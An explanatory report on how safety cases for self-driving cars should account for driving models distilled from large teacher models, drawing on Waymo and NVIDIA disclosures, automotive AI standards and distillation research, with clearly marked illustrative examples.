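# Safety cases for autonomous vehicles trained by large foundation models

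## How a large model trains the model in the car

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a self-driving car, the system is the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task. The stated use is the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer has approved the ADS to drive. The top-level claim is usually "absence of unreasonable risk", meaning that the remaining risk is acceptable.

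SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver has to watch the road and step in when something goes wrong. At level 4 the ADS does everything within its ODD, and the driver's seat can be empty. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates at level 4. Tesla sells car owners a level 2 system called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

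Until a few years ago, the software in autonomous cars was mostly a chain of modules for perception, prediction and planning, which engineers built and tuned separately. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) places the decisive shift to large neural networks in 2024 and 2025. Some developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The best foundation models are too slow or too costly to run in a car, so the developer keeps the large model in the data centre as a teacher and uses it to train a smaller student model, which drives the car. The usual method is distillation, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs or internal representations.

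Using one model to train another makes it harder to define what the safety case is about. The student drives on public roads, so the argument has to hold for the student, and more narrowly for one release, meaning one version of the ADS approved for one deployment. But much of the student's skill comes from the teacher, and some of its errors may too. A good test result for the teacher is weak evidence about the student if distillation lost something. Testing only the student may miss rare errors that began in the teacher.

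### Waymo's teachers and students

The model in the car must be small enough to run quickly on the car's own computer. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer that works entirely onboard and has milliseconds to turn sensor data into a driving decision. Waymo's custom chips for processing sensor data deliver more than 1,000 trillion operations per second, which is a lot for a car, but the computer must still meet that deadline and can't use a data centre for help.

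Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, is the fullest public account of how the models fit together. The central model, the Waymo Foundation Model, has two encoders and a decoder. The Sensor Fusion Encoder, built for fast reactions, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects with their attributes, and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry information from one part of a network to another.

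The second encoder is a vision-language model (VLM), which processes images and text together. Waymo trained it "using Gemini", Google's general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it on driving data. It handles unusual scenes that require general knowledge. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that only looks for free space could drive past, but the VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, adds that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own. They give the driving system high-level "hints", while sensor fusion handles the split-second work.

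Both encoders feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces maps, generates paths for the car and outputs signals for checking those paths. A separate onboard validation layer checks paths before the car drives them.

Waymo adapts this foundation model to three jobs, which gives it three kinds of teacher:

- The Driver teachers generate driving actions.
- The Simulator teachers generate worlds to drive in.
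- The Critic teachers grade the driving.

Waymo then distils each kind of teacher model into smaller students. Only the Driver student goes into the car, where it has to react quickly. The Simulator and Critic students stay in the cloud and are needed because the teachers are too large to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles. The Driver student has the same layout as the foundation model, which Waymo says gets the most out of distillation.

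According to the post, distillation allows Waymo to "retain the superior performance of large models" in the small ones. A safety case needs evidence for this claim more than for any other in the post, but the post provides none. It gives no model sizes and does not compare a teacher with its student on the same scenes. The phrase "trained using Gemini" is also vague. It could mean that the VLM started from Gemini's weights or that it learned from Gemini's answers. The link to Gemini is clearer for EMMA, an earlier research model. *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a set of 2025 Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, describes EMMA as a driving model "based on Gemini" that turns camera images and a route command into future positions for the car.

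### From a flagged error to a new release

Suppose a Waymo car stops to let a passenger out with its front end sticking into a bicycle lane. The example is invented, but the steps that follow come from Waymo's two posts.

A Critic student flags the stop in the driving logs. Waymo can also learn of it through complaints from riders and local people. Automatic labelling models then sort the recording into a category, and Waymo generates a better version of the behaviour, such as a stop ten metres further on with the lane clear. Waymo retrains the Driver on this version and runs it through the scene in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fix worked. Finally, Waymo applies its safety framework, which has twelve acceptance criteria. Waymo says it deploys the new Driver only after using the framework to confirm the absence of unreasonable risk.

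Waymo calls this the outer learning loop. In an inner loop, the Driver practises only in simulation, using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards and penalties for its actions. Waymo puts the driving under review at millions of road miles a week, plus tens of billions of miles in simulation, and says that this automation frees its engineers to work on the most complex cases.

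The posts do not specify whether the correction goes into the teacher or directly into the student. If Waymo retrains the teacher and distils again, the new student may behave differently in situations that have nothing to do with bicycle lanes. If Waymo adjusts only the student, it becomes less like the teacher, and older evidence about the teacher becomes less relevant with every release. Either way, retraining can change other behaviour, because a neural network has no separate part for stopping near bicycle lanes. The safety case for the old release therefore does not automatically apply to the new one.

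Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, and it feeds the driverless data back into training. Each new Driver therefore learns partly from the driving of earlier Drivers and from whichever of their mistakes the Critic detected.

### Labels, explanations, rewards and invented scenes

A large model can shape a small one without direct copying, and the best-documented examples come from NVIDIA. Its Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models, which take in camera video and output text and a path to drive. The first was *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which NVIDIA later renamed Alpamayo 1. It writes a short explanation linking a driving decision to its causes, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation, and then produces the path.

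A second, smaller network called the action expert generates the path. In training, NVIDIA mixes a real sequence of accelerations and curvatures, *a*, with random noise, *ε*, and the network learns to predict the difference *a* − *ε*. On the road, it starts from pure noise and takes five to ten small steps in the predicted direction, using the camera data and the written explanation as inputs. Because the explanation is an input, it is meant to influence the driving, not just describe it afterwards.

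Alpamayo has grown since then. NVIDIA's model card *Alpamayo 1* (2025) lists about 10 billion parameters and 80,000 hours of driving video. The card for the current version, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), lists 34 billion parameters and about 115,000 hours. In NVIDIA's test, the newer model used about 76 GB of memory (72,115 MiB), more than the 64 GB in DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's in-car computer. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a company fact sheet, accordingly describes all the published Alpamayo models as cloud-side teachers and says that distilled students will run in the car.

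**Automatic labels.** Alpamayo learns from written explanations of driving decisions. People did some of the labelling, but NVIDIA used large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 to do it at scale. The labelling model looked for the causes of a decision in the two seconds of video before it, then used the next six seconds to establish what the car did. This split keeps the model from citing a cause that the driver could not yet have seen. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, around 10% of the data for training and evaluation needs to be verified by humans. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to check the labels by answering true-or-false questions, and its verdicts agreed with those of human evaluators 92% of the time.

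Alpamayo-R1 is built on Cosmos-Reason, an NVIDIA model that was itself trained partly on the outputs of other companies' models. Those outputs included reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and driving labels from a teacher model such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

NVIDIA compared models trained only on paths with models trained on explanations as well. On difficult scenes, adding explanations reduced the average error of the best of six predicted paths from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, or about 12%. Across 75 hard simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, which is a real if uncertain gain. The paper also reports 25% fewer close encounters with other road users, but this is a drop from 4% to 3%, or about one scenario, and each figure has an error margin of two to three percentage points. The other traffic in these simulations replayed its recorded movements and could not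 react to the car.

**Rewards.** After this stage NVIDIA used reinforcement learning on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters. For each scene the model produces a group of answers, each answer gets a reward, and training favours the ones that beat the group's average. A large reasoning model supplied part of the reward by scoring explanations from 0 to 5 against the reference explanation. A simple rule-based program checked whether the path did what the explanation said. A third reward covered the path itself and penalised collisions, jerky motion and distance from the path of the expert driver. NVIDIA added the rewards one at a time:

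| Training | Average path error | Explanation score (0–5) | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Explanation reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Explanation and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, where a large model graded only the explanations, the explanations got much better but the driving matched them less often. Anyone who read only the explanations would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved in every respect. With the consistency reward, explanations matched the path more often than before any reinforcement learning, and the path error fell below its starting value. Even with all three rewards, about one explanation in six failed the match, including those the program could not parse. NVIDIA proposes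 these explanations as material for safety validation. On these numbers, they are useful for finding faults but unreliable as proof of why the car did something.

Training with rewards can also replace human examples entirely. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) turned driving logs into interactive simulations and trained a teacher in them by trial and error. The teacher had privileged information, meaning inputs that the final planner does not get. A camera-only student then learned from the teacher's paths, without using human paths as examples. The student can therefore move beyond human driving habits, but it has to act on less information than the teacher it imitates.

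**Synthetic scenes.** The fourth route changes the scenes the student practises on. Waymo's Simulator can alter the weather or time of day in a real scene from a text prompt. A separate input, which Waymo calls "semantic conditioning", controls the other road users and the traffic lights. Wayve, a British developer, generates scenes in which the car drifts over a lane line or meets oncoming traffic, which it calls "bad dreams", according to ZenML's *End-to-End Foundation Models for Self-Driving Vehicles at Scale* (2025). That source is a third-party summary of a Wayve talk. If the generator gets the behaviour of a skidding truck wrong, the student learns to respond to movements a real truck wouldn't make.

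Direct distillation remains the closest link between two models, and it can copy more than the final planned path. In *RT-VLA* (2026), an academic system, a frozen teacher supervises the student's visual features, planned positions and language outputs. Another option is to cut parts out of the large model until it is small enough for the car, which *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) tries on Alpamayo.

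### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything above about Waymo's training comes from Waymo. The account is detailed and internally consistent, but nobody outside the company can download the teacher model, run the student model alongside it, or see how many flagged errors recurred after a fix. Outsiders can study how the cars behave on the road, but that is only indirect evidence of how Waymo trained the software.

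NVIDIA is more open about its teachers. It has released the weights of the Alpamayo models, and researchers have used them. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) analyzed the 3,462 lines of published code to find which steps take the most time. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) trained a competing model with 68 million parameters, roughly 150 times fewer than Alpamayo 1, on about 1,800 hours of public data in under a day. It scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator. About seven of those hours came from AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have helped, but size alone still does not make a model a good driving teacher.

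KE:SAI points out that NVIDIA did not release the 80,000 hours of training data behind Alpamayo 1. This makes even simple facts hard to settle. The NVIDIA model card lists 700,000 reasoning traces for the model, while the later NVIDIA fact sheet lists 3 million. The fact sheet also attributes to the paper a 35% cut in close encounters, but the paper reported that figure for leaving the road. These are probably small errors, but a safety case that cited the fact sheet would be wrong about which danger had been reduced.

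The student model may also be less open than its teacher. NVIDIA lets companies sell distilled models without asking permission, and a carmaker could keep its student entirely private. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with Alpamayo students around late 2026 or early 2027. The published test scores are for the large models, and NVIDIA states in its model card that anyone who builds one into a product must do additional testing first.

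Less is public about Wayve and Tesla. ZenML's summary reports that Wayve compresses a large foundation model into one that runs on 75 watts in the car and uses AI to pick training examples from its recordings, but it gives no figures on how the compression affects driving quality. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that Tesla's Full Self-Driving has used a single network from camera input to vehicle controls since version 12 in 2024. They also describe a training loop for large driving models in general, much like Waymo's, in which the fleet flags useful data, the developer retrains with reinforcement learning, and a distilled model goes back to the cars. Their account is an academic reading of the industry, not a disclosure by Tesla, so it cannot establish which teacher model, if any, was used to train a particular Tesla release.

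## What the safety case must argue

In the safety case, the developer must connect facts about how it trained its models to a claim about the release, because those facts alone do not show whether the release is safe. UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous products, ties the argument to "a given application in a given environment", so a case for robotaxis in dry Phoenix does not cover robotaxis in snowy Denver.

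### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes how claims, evidence and argument fit together in a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car yields to cyclists at roundabouts". Evidence is whatever bears on the claim, such as test results or a hazard analysis. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows that also shows the assumptions behind each claim.

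The argument is usually inductive, meaning the evidence makes the claim more likely but doesn't prove it. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises, if true, would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. A case that is sound on release day can therefore become unsound a year later if the roads have changed and nobody has updated the document.

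A defeater is a reason a claim might fail. Suppose the evidence for the roundabout claim is 5,000 simulated roundabouts without an error. A recording of a Waymo car cutting off a real cyclist would contradict the claim. If the simulated cyclists never wobble, the evidence is weaker than it looks. And if every simulated roundabout had one lane while the ODD includes roundabouts with two, the tests may be good, but they don't show that the claim holds for two-lane roundabouts.

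Developers have to look for defeaters deliberately, because people who write a safety case naturally collect support for it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases on these grounds. Some defeaters appear only after release. For these, UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, measurements attached to a claim to detect when it may have become false. A rising rate of perception errors gives an earlier warning than a crash does.

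### How Waymo builds its case

In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain Waymo's method for making a safety case. They call it a paper about methods, not results, and the safety case itself remains internal. The safety case's top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and it covers the whole driverless ride-hailing service, including remote assistance and roadside help.

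Waymo sorts hazards into three layers:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot caused by where the sensors sit.
- Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to someone.
- In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as a malicious person getting into the car.

For each layer, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, which are tests of whether the remaining risk is low enough. Each criterion gets a claim with two subclaims, that the criterion is reasonable and that Waymo has credible evidence of meeting it. Waymo has to argue both because a car can easily meet a criterion that is a poor test of risk.

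Waymo presents its argument in tables instead of tree diagrams. Each row has the context, the argument, a link to the evidence, the limitations and a counter-argument. Waymo added the last two columns to combat confirmation bias, and the counter-argument column must include alternatives and Waymo's reasons for rejecting them. Waymo sensibly has different people write the safety case and run the evaluations, and has another reviewer check for bias, but all of them work for Waymo.

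The method also reveals gaps. Collision avoidance testing, for example, only covers conflicts that other road users start. When Favarò and colleagues map it onto the range of behavioural hazards, conflicts started by the Waymo car are left uncovered, so another method has to address them.

### Twelve criteria for a release

The 2023 paper did not specify what Waymo checks before it approves a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives twelve criteria for that decision. Some measure the car's performance, and others check whether Waymo has carried out a safety process properly.

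| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Type |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and misuse, and whether the planned analyses and fixes are complete | Process |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible and harmful an attack would be, and how Waymo deals with serious weaknesses | Process |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its checks | Process |
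| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others start, against a reference driver | Performance |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark | Performance |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving | Performance |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Performance |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Performance |
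| High severity assessment | Coverage of, and behaviour in, situations that could cause serious injury | Performance |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether Waymo has dealt with known bugs, rated by their worst plausible harm | Process |
| Risk management | Whether Waymo resolves risks above "very low" on time | Process |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet and reactions to new risks | Process |

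The paper names system safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety as examples of process criteria. Judging by their wording, cybersecurity and conservative severity estimates are also process criteria, since both depend on how Waymo handles the problems it finds.

One fault can fall under several criteria. A car that stops with its front end in a bicycle lane may be breaking a traffic rule, blocking progress and endangering a cyclist. Waymo wants this overlap because it does not believe any single method can cover all the risks.

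Waymo combines the twelve results by judgement because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources into one number. No criterion formally outranks another, although single events have blocked a release or restricted one already on the road.

Three groups make the release decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or rejects the release and is accountable for the result. The Board also approves the targets. Waymo sets or reconfirms them before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them for a release that is doing badly. Outsiders still have to trust that Waymo chose the right targets.

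When the board approves a release, it also decides how Waymo will deploy it. The board can exclude difficult conditions, such as denser fog, from the ODD, and it can release the software to the fleet in stages, with extra monitoring at the start. It can also cap the total mileage and allot fewer miles to cities with more uncertain weather.

The mileage cap limits the damage from a wrong prediction while Waymo collects the data to correct it, though it doesn't make any mile safer. The expected number of serious crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven. Suppose Waymo predicts 0.02 serious crashes per million miles but the true rate is 0.2 (both numbers are invented). Over 50 million miles, the expected number of serious crashes would be ten instead of one. With a cap of 2 million miles, it would be 0.4 even at the higher rate.

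### What the criteria leave out

In their 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets because they want industry and regulators to agree first on which measurements to use. Readers therefore can't tell what score would fail a release, or whether the current release passed comfortably. The paper also doesn't cover the design and development work before the approval review. Its criteria apply to any ADS, whatever its technology or architecture.

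Because of the last two limits, the same twelve criteria would still apply if Waymo replaced its teacher models or stopped using distillation. The criteria are for judging the release and include no guidance on how to assure a teacher model.

Waymo's 2023 paper includes development practices in the safety case and describes safety as emerging gradually from good engineering. *Safe to Deploy*, the company's post about the twelve criteria, adds that the full safety case contains further evidence on process and performance. That evidence may well cover the teachers, but Waymo has not published it.

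PlusAI, which develops driverless trucks with end-to-end AI models, gives training data more prominence. One of the five pillars of its published framework includes how the company collects, processes and selects data and derives training data from it. PlusAI has released only the top three levels of claims, so the public cannot judge how good the evidence is.

### Is testing the student enough?

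One view is that the safety case should cover the finished student, not its training. Only the student drives the car, and it can drive well despite some bad labels if its other training data corrected for them. Test results also let a regulator compare companies that use distillation with those that don't, without asking for trade secrets.

Training records are also hard to interpret. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) points out that traditional failure analysis relies on traceable chains of cause and effect, which a network with millions of interacting parameters lacks. An auditor could check every label and still be unable to predict what the student will do at a particular junction.

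Waymo's twelve criteria come close to this view, but Waymo does not fully hold it. Half the criteria concern processes, and Favarò and colleagues state that the twelve are not sufficient by themselves.

The opposing view is that the safety case also needs evidence about training, because tests can't rule out the rarest failures. If a student fails in a fraction *p* of encounters, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 3,000 encounters without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. To show a rate below one in a million, the developer needs about three million encounters without a failure, all relevant to the release under review.

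Waymo combines tests of the new release with data from older releases that "remain behaviorally relevant". After retraining, someone has to decide which older data still qualify, and it's hard to see how they could do that without knowing what changed in the training.

Repeated testing can also mislead. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, warns that developers can always add one failed example to the training data and find a model that gets it right. This doesn't show that the model can handle other cases of the same kind. It therefore calls for the final test data to be hidden from the developers. The warning applies to Waymo's outer loop, which tests each fix on the scene that exposed the error. Passing that test shows that Waymo fixed one bad stop. To support a claim about bicycle lanes in general, Waymo would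 also need to test the model on scenes that played no part in the fix.

Wagner and Carlan argue more broadly that a developer can't have enough crash data before deployment to prove that its cars are safer than human drivers, so it should rely on testing, engineering rigour, feedback after release and a good safety culture. For a distilled student, engineering rigour has to include the training, because most of the engineering happened there.

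*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) traces some ways training decisions could lead to failures on the road. If the data contain no accident scenes or extreme weather, the model may misjudge them when they occur. Heavy compression to fit the car's computer can make the model less robust and easier to tamper with. The paper's table comes from a literature review and does not measure how often these problems occur, so it is more useful as a list of problems to check for than as an estimate of risk.

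Pitale and colleagues also include training in their analysis, despite their doubts about tracing causes. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. An outdated training set, for example one without new types of e-scooter, gets 9 × 6 × 4 = 216. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, can cause the model to detect obstacles that aren't there. That failure gets 9 × 7 × 4 = 252, the joint highest score. The scores are expert judgements about a reference design, not measurements from cars.

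Testing the student is a more basic requirement than evidence about its training, and good training records don't justify releasing an untested student. But some failures are too rare to appear in tests, and a developer with no evidence about training will mostly discover them on the road.

### What the standards require

The main standards do ask about training, but their authors mostly had smaller and simpler models in mind.

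UL 4600 gives developers prompts, which Wagner and Carlan summarise as "Have you considered this?", and the developer must answer and defend the answer. The standard does not prescribe how to structure the safety case, but it emphasises analysing how a change to the system affects the case. A new teacher model or a new round of distillation would be a natural subject for such an analysis.

ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't cope with glare. According to Pitale and colleagues, the standard recommends analysing the offline training process for possible failures but gives little guidance on analysing a system's architecture.

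ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is the car industry's specification for AI. It covers data quality and completeness, the tools that support AI development, and the evidence for a safety argument. Its scope has two gaps, and both apply to a teacher model in a data centre. It does not cover the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, although developers may use it as a reference where no other guidance exists. It also gives no specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI.

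The British standards body BSI has published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), but it covers an object detector. Pitale and colleagues conclude that the current standards lack specific provisions for foundation models.

York's AMLAS method goes into the most detail about training. It has six stages, from defining what the model must do safely to deploying it in the vehicle. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published in 2022, used AMLAS to build a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking model. The paper counts 34 pieces of evidence that the method produces.

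The 2021 AMLAS guidance requires developers to show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and to record how the data were produced. For accuracy, it suggests having several people agree on each label, or asking an expert to check a random sample. Developers who add simulated data have to identify how the simulation differs from reality and show that the differences don't matter for safety.

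*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also covers pre-trained models. In its example, a team builds a road-sign detector for a car, starting from the weights of a network that drove a truck. The team has to record why it expects those weights to suit the new vehicle. Later it quantises the model for the car's computer and repeats the verification tests on that computer, because the smaller version may perform worse. A distilled student model needs similar retesting.

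Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and note that generative AI is not their main concern. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning, which Waymo uses in its inner loop.

None of these standards settles whether a teacher is a source of data, a development tool or a component of the car. The answer affects what evidence a developer has to produce:

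- **As a source of data**, the teacher produces labels, and the developer checks them like any others. This suits NVIDIA's written explanations of driving decisions. It works less well when the student copies the teacher's internal representations, because no person can look at a string of numbers and tell whether it is correct.
- **As a tool**, the teacher comes under rules like those in ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in car electronics. The developer asks whether an error in the tool could get into the product and how likely someone is to notice, and then qualifies the critical tools. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800*, a vendor's guide, applies these rules to data annotation tools and training platforms. The difficulty is that a faulty compiler breaks its specification, while a teacher that misjudges a cyclist may have no specification to break.
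- **As a component**, the teacher would need the same assurance as anything else in the car. This is too strict for a model that never leaves the data centre. But if a developer makes the student by cutting parts out of the teacher, some of the teacher's weights end up in the car, and the objection no longer holds.

The evidence in a safety case should depend on what passes from teacher to student. Labels need data checks, a teacher that trains the student directly needs tool qualification, and inherited weights need the same scrutiny as a reused component. A developer that uses all three routes needs all three kinds of evidence.

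### Patterns for models that follow instructions

Researchers have begun to write reusable safety arguments for newer driving models. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers vision-language-action models that take instructions from a user. A car driven by such a model might obey an order to reverse without checking for a pedestrian behind it.

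Yu and colleagues offer two templates, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The second is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination. They fill in the templates by combining the instructions with nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. They also extend the usual hazard analysis, which only lists what could go wrong, to include what should happen when an instruction is safe.

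The example safety case is for SimLingo, an academic driving model that uses only a camera and runs in the CARLA simulator. Its top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the stated context limits this claim to CARLA. It leaves ambiguous and adversarial instructions for future work.

The templates address a hazard that Waymo's twelve criteria don't single out, but they don't deal with where the model's abilities came from. If a developer distilled a student model from one that refuses dangerous orders, the safety case would still need evidence that the student refuses them.

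### A worked example: yielding to pedestrians at night

The following claim tree is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Its top claim, "the student yields to pedestrians at night", covers one release on lit streets at up to 40 km/h.

The developer first has to make "yields" measurable. A car travelling at speed *v* that takes time *t* to react and then brakes at rate *a* needs *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), with half a second to react and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 5.6 + 15.4 = 21 metres. The student must therefore recognise the need to yield at least 21 metres before the pedestrian's path. Paterson and colleagues set a similar requirement for their road-sign detector, which must locate a stop sign correctly in 95% of video frames within 80 metres.

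Four branches support the top claim:

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher labels | The teacher finds pedestrians in night recordings | People use lidar and video to find 10,000 pedestrians, then check the teacher's labels | The people miss the same pedestrians as the teacher |
| Distillation | The student keeps the teacher's ability to yield at night | Both models run on the same unseen night scenes | Good average agreement hides a loss in heavy rain |
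| Finished release | The student yields in time on the car's own computer | No failures in 3,000 night crossings hidden from the developers | The test leaves out the pedestrians whom the student misses |
| Monitoring | The developer will notice and act if the top claim becomes false | Late braking near pedestrians, with a limit that suspends night service | A pedestrian whom the car never detects triggers no alert |

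The finished-release branch supports the top claim most directly. By the earlier formula, 3,000 crossings without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

Now suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the label check wore dark clothing, and that the teacher missed 30 of them, or 0.3% of all 10,000. Suppose also that the developer used the teacher to search its recordings for the 3,000 test crossings. The test would then leave out the pedestrians the teacher missed. A student that learned the same blind spot could fail to yield to every one of them, a failure rate three times the supposed limit, and still get a perfect score.

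A larger test wouldn't help if the developer chose the crossings the same way. With 30,000 crossings, the claimed limit would fall to 0.01%, even further below the true rate. The developer has to find the crossings without the teacher, include enough pedestrians in dark clothing, and run the test again. The developer would know to do this only if someone had checked the teacher's labels.

The monitoring branch has the same weakness, since the car can't report a pedestrian it didn't detect. The developer could have people review a random sample of night recordings, and could treat complaints from pedestrians as possible evidence against the claim. If these showed the student was missing people in dark clothing, the developer would have to withdraw the top claim and take night driving out of the ODD until a new release passed the corrected test.

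## Experiments on what a student model inherits and loses

In the night-driving example, the developer checked the distillation step by running the teacher and the student on the same unseen scenes. Researchers have made many such comparisons, mostly with image classifiers and language models, and more recently with driving models. The students often score about as well as their teachers overall, but they get different inputs wrong.

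### The distillation loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write out the standard loss for distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean proposed in 2015. Suppose a model must decide whether an object is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a traffic cone. It gives each class *j* a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For the student, the probabilities are:

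*sⱼ*(*τ*) = exp(*aⱼ*/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*aₖ*/*τ*)

Here *aⱼ* is the student's raw score for class *j*, the sum runs over all classes *k*, and *τ* is a setting called the temperature. The teacher's probabilities, *tⱼ*(*τ*), come from its own raw scores in the same way. The student's loss on one example is:

*L* = −*α* Σⱼ *yⱼ* log *sⱼ*(1) − (1 − *α*) *τ*² Σⱼ *tⱼ*(*τ*) log *sⱼ*(*τ*)

The part with *yⱼ* is the ordinary loss for training on labels. *yⱼ* is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, so this part grows as the student gives the labelled class a lower probability. The part with *tⱼ* grows as the student's probabilities move further from the teacher's. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts, and *τ*² keeps the teacher's part from shrinking as the temperature rises.

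A higher temperature gives more weight to the teacher's second and third choices. If the teacher's raw scores for pedestrian, cyclist and cone are 4, 2 and 0, its probabilities at *τ* = 1 are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At *τ* = 4 they are 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. The student then learns that this pedestrian looks more like a cyclist than like a cone, which a plain label leaves out.

The part of the student's loss that compares it with the teacher doesn't depend on what the object really is. If the teacher is 95% sure that a cyclist in the dark is a road sign, the student reduces this part of its loss by making the same mistake. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses this case mathematically. When the teacher misses some structure in the task, the student gets closer to the teacher while its true error stops falling.

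Driving developers can also have the student copy things other than class probabilities:

| What the student copies | How the loss measures a mismatch | What a low loss can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | The formula above | Mistakes that the teacher makes with confidence |
| Internal features | The average difference between two lists of numbers | Small differences that still change the planned path |
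| Planned paths | The average distance between matching points | The half-metre that decides whether the car hits a cyclist |
| Reasoning traces | How improbable the student finds each word of the teacher's explanation | A fluent explanation that doesn't match the driving |

A student trained to copy the teacher's paths can average two safe paths into an unsafe one. Suppose the teacher passes a parked van on the left in half of the training scenes and on the right in the other half. A student that can't tell these scenes apart, and that minimises the squared distance to the teacher's path, does best by aiming for the middle, where the van is. A student that outputs probabilities avoids this because it can assign 50% to each side.

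Reasoning seems to be the hardest of these to pass on. *Drive-KD* (2026) distilled vision-language models' answers to questions about driving scenes. One student with about a billion parameters raised its average score from 25.53 to 43.47. It roughly matched the much larger GPT-5.1 on planning questions but stayed further behind on reasoning. These scores don't measure how well the student drives.

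### Small errors that compound

Unlike an image classifier's mistake, a car's mistake changes what it sees next. If a student model drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb, it may drift further, because its training recordings show mostly well-centred driving and so contain few examples of how to recover. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe how such errors can build up until the car leaves its route or crashes.

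In a hypothetical example, a student plans ten times a second for ten seconds, or *T* = 100 steps, and errs at each step with probability *ε* = 0.001. If it recovers from every error immediately, the expected number of bad steps is *εT* = 0.1. If it never recovers, one error spoils all the remaining steps, and the expected number is about *εT*²/2 = 5. The two students would look the same in a test that scored each step separately on recorded scenes.

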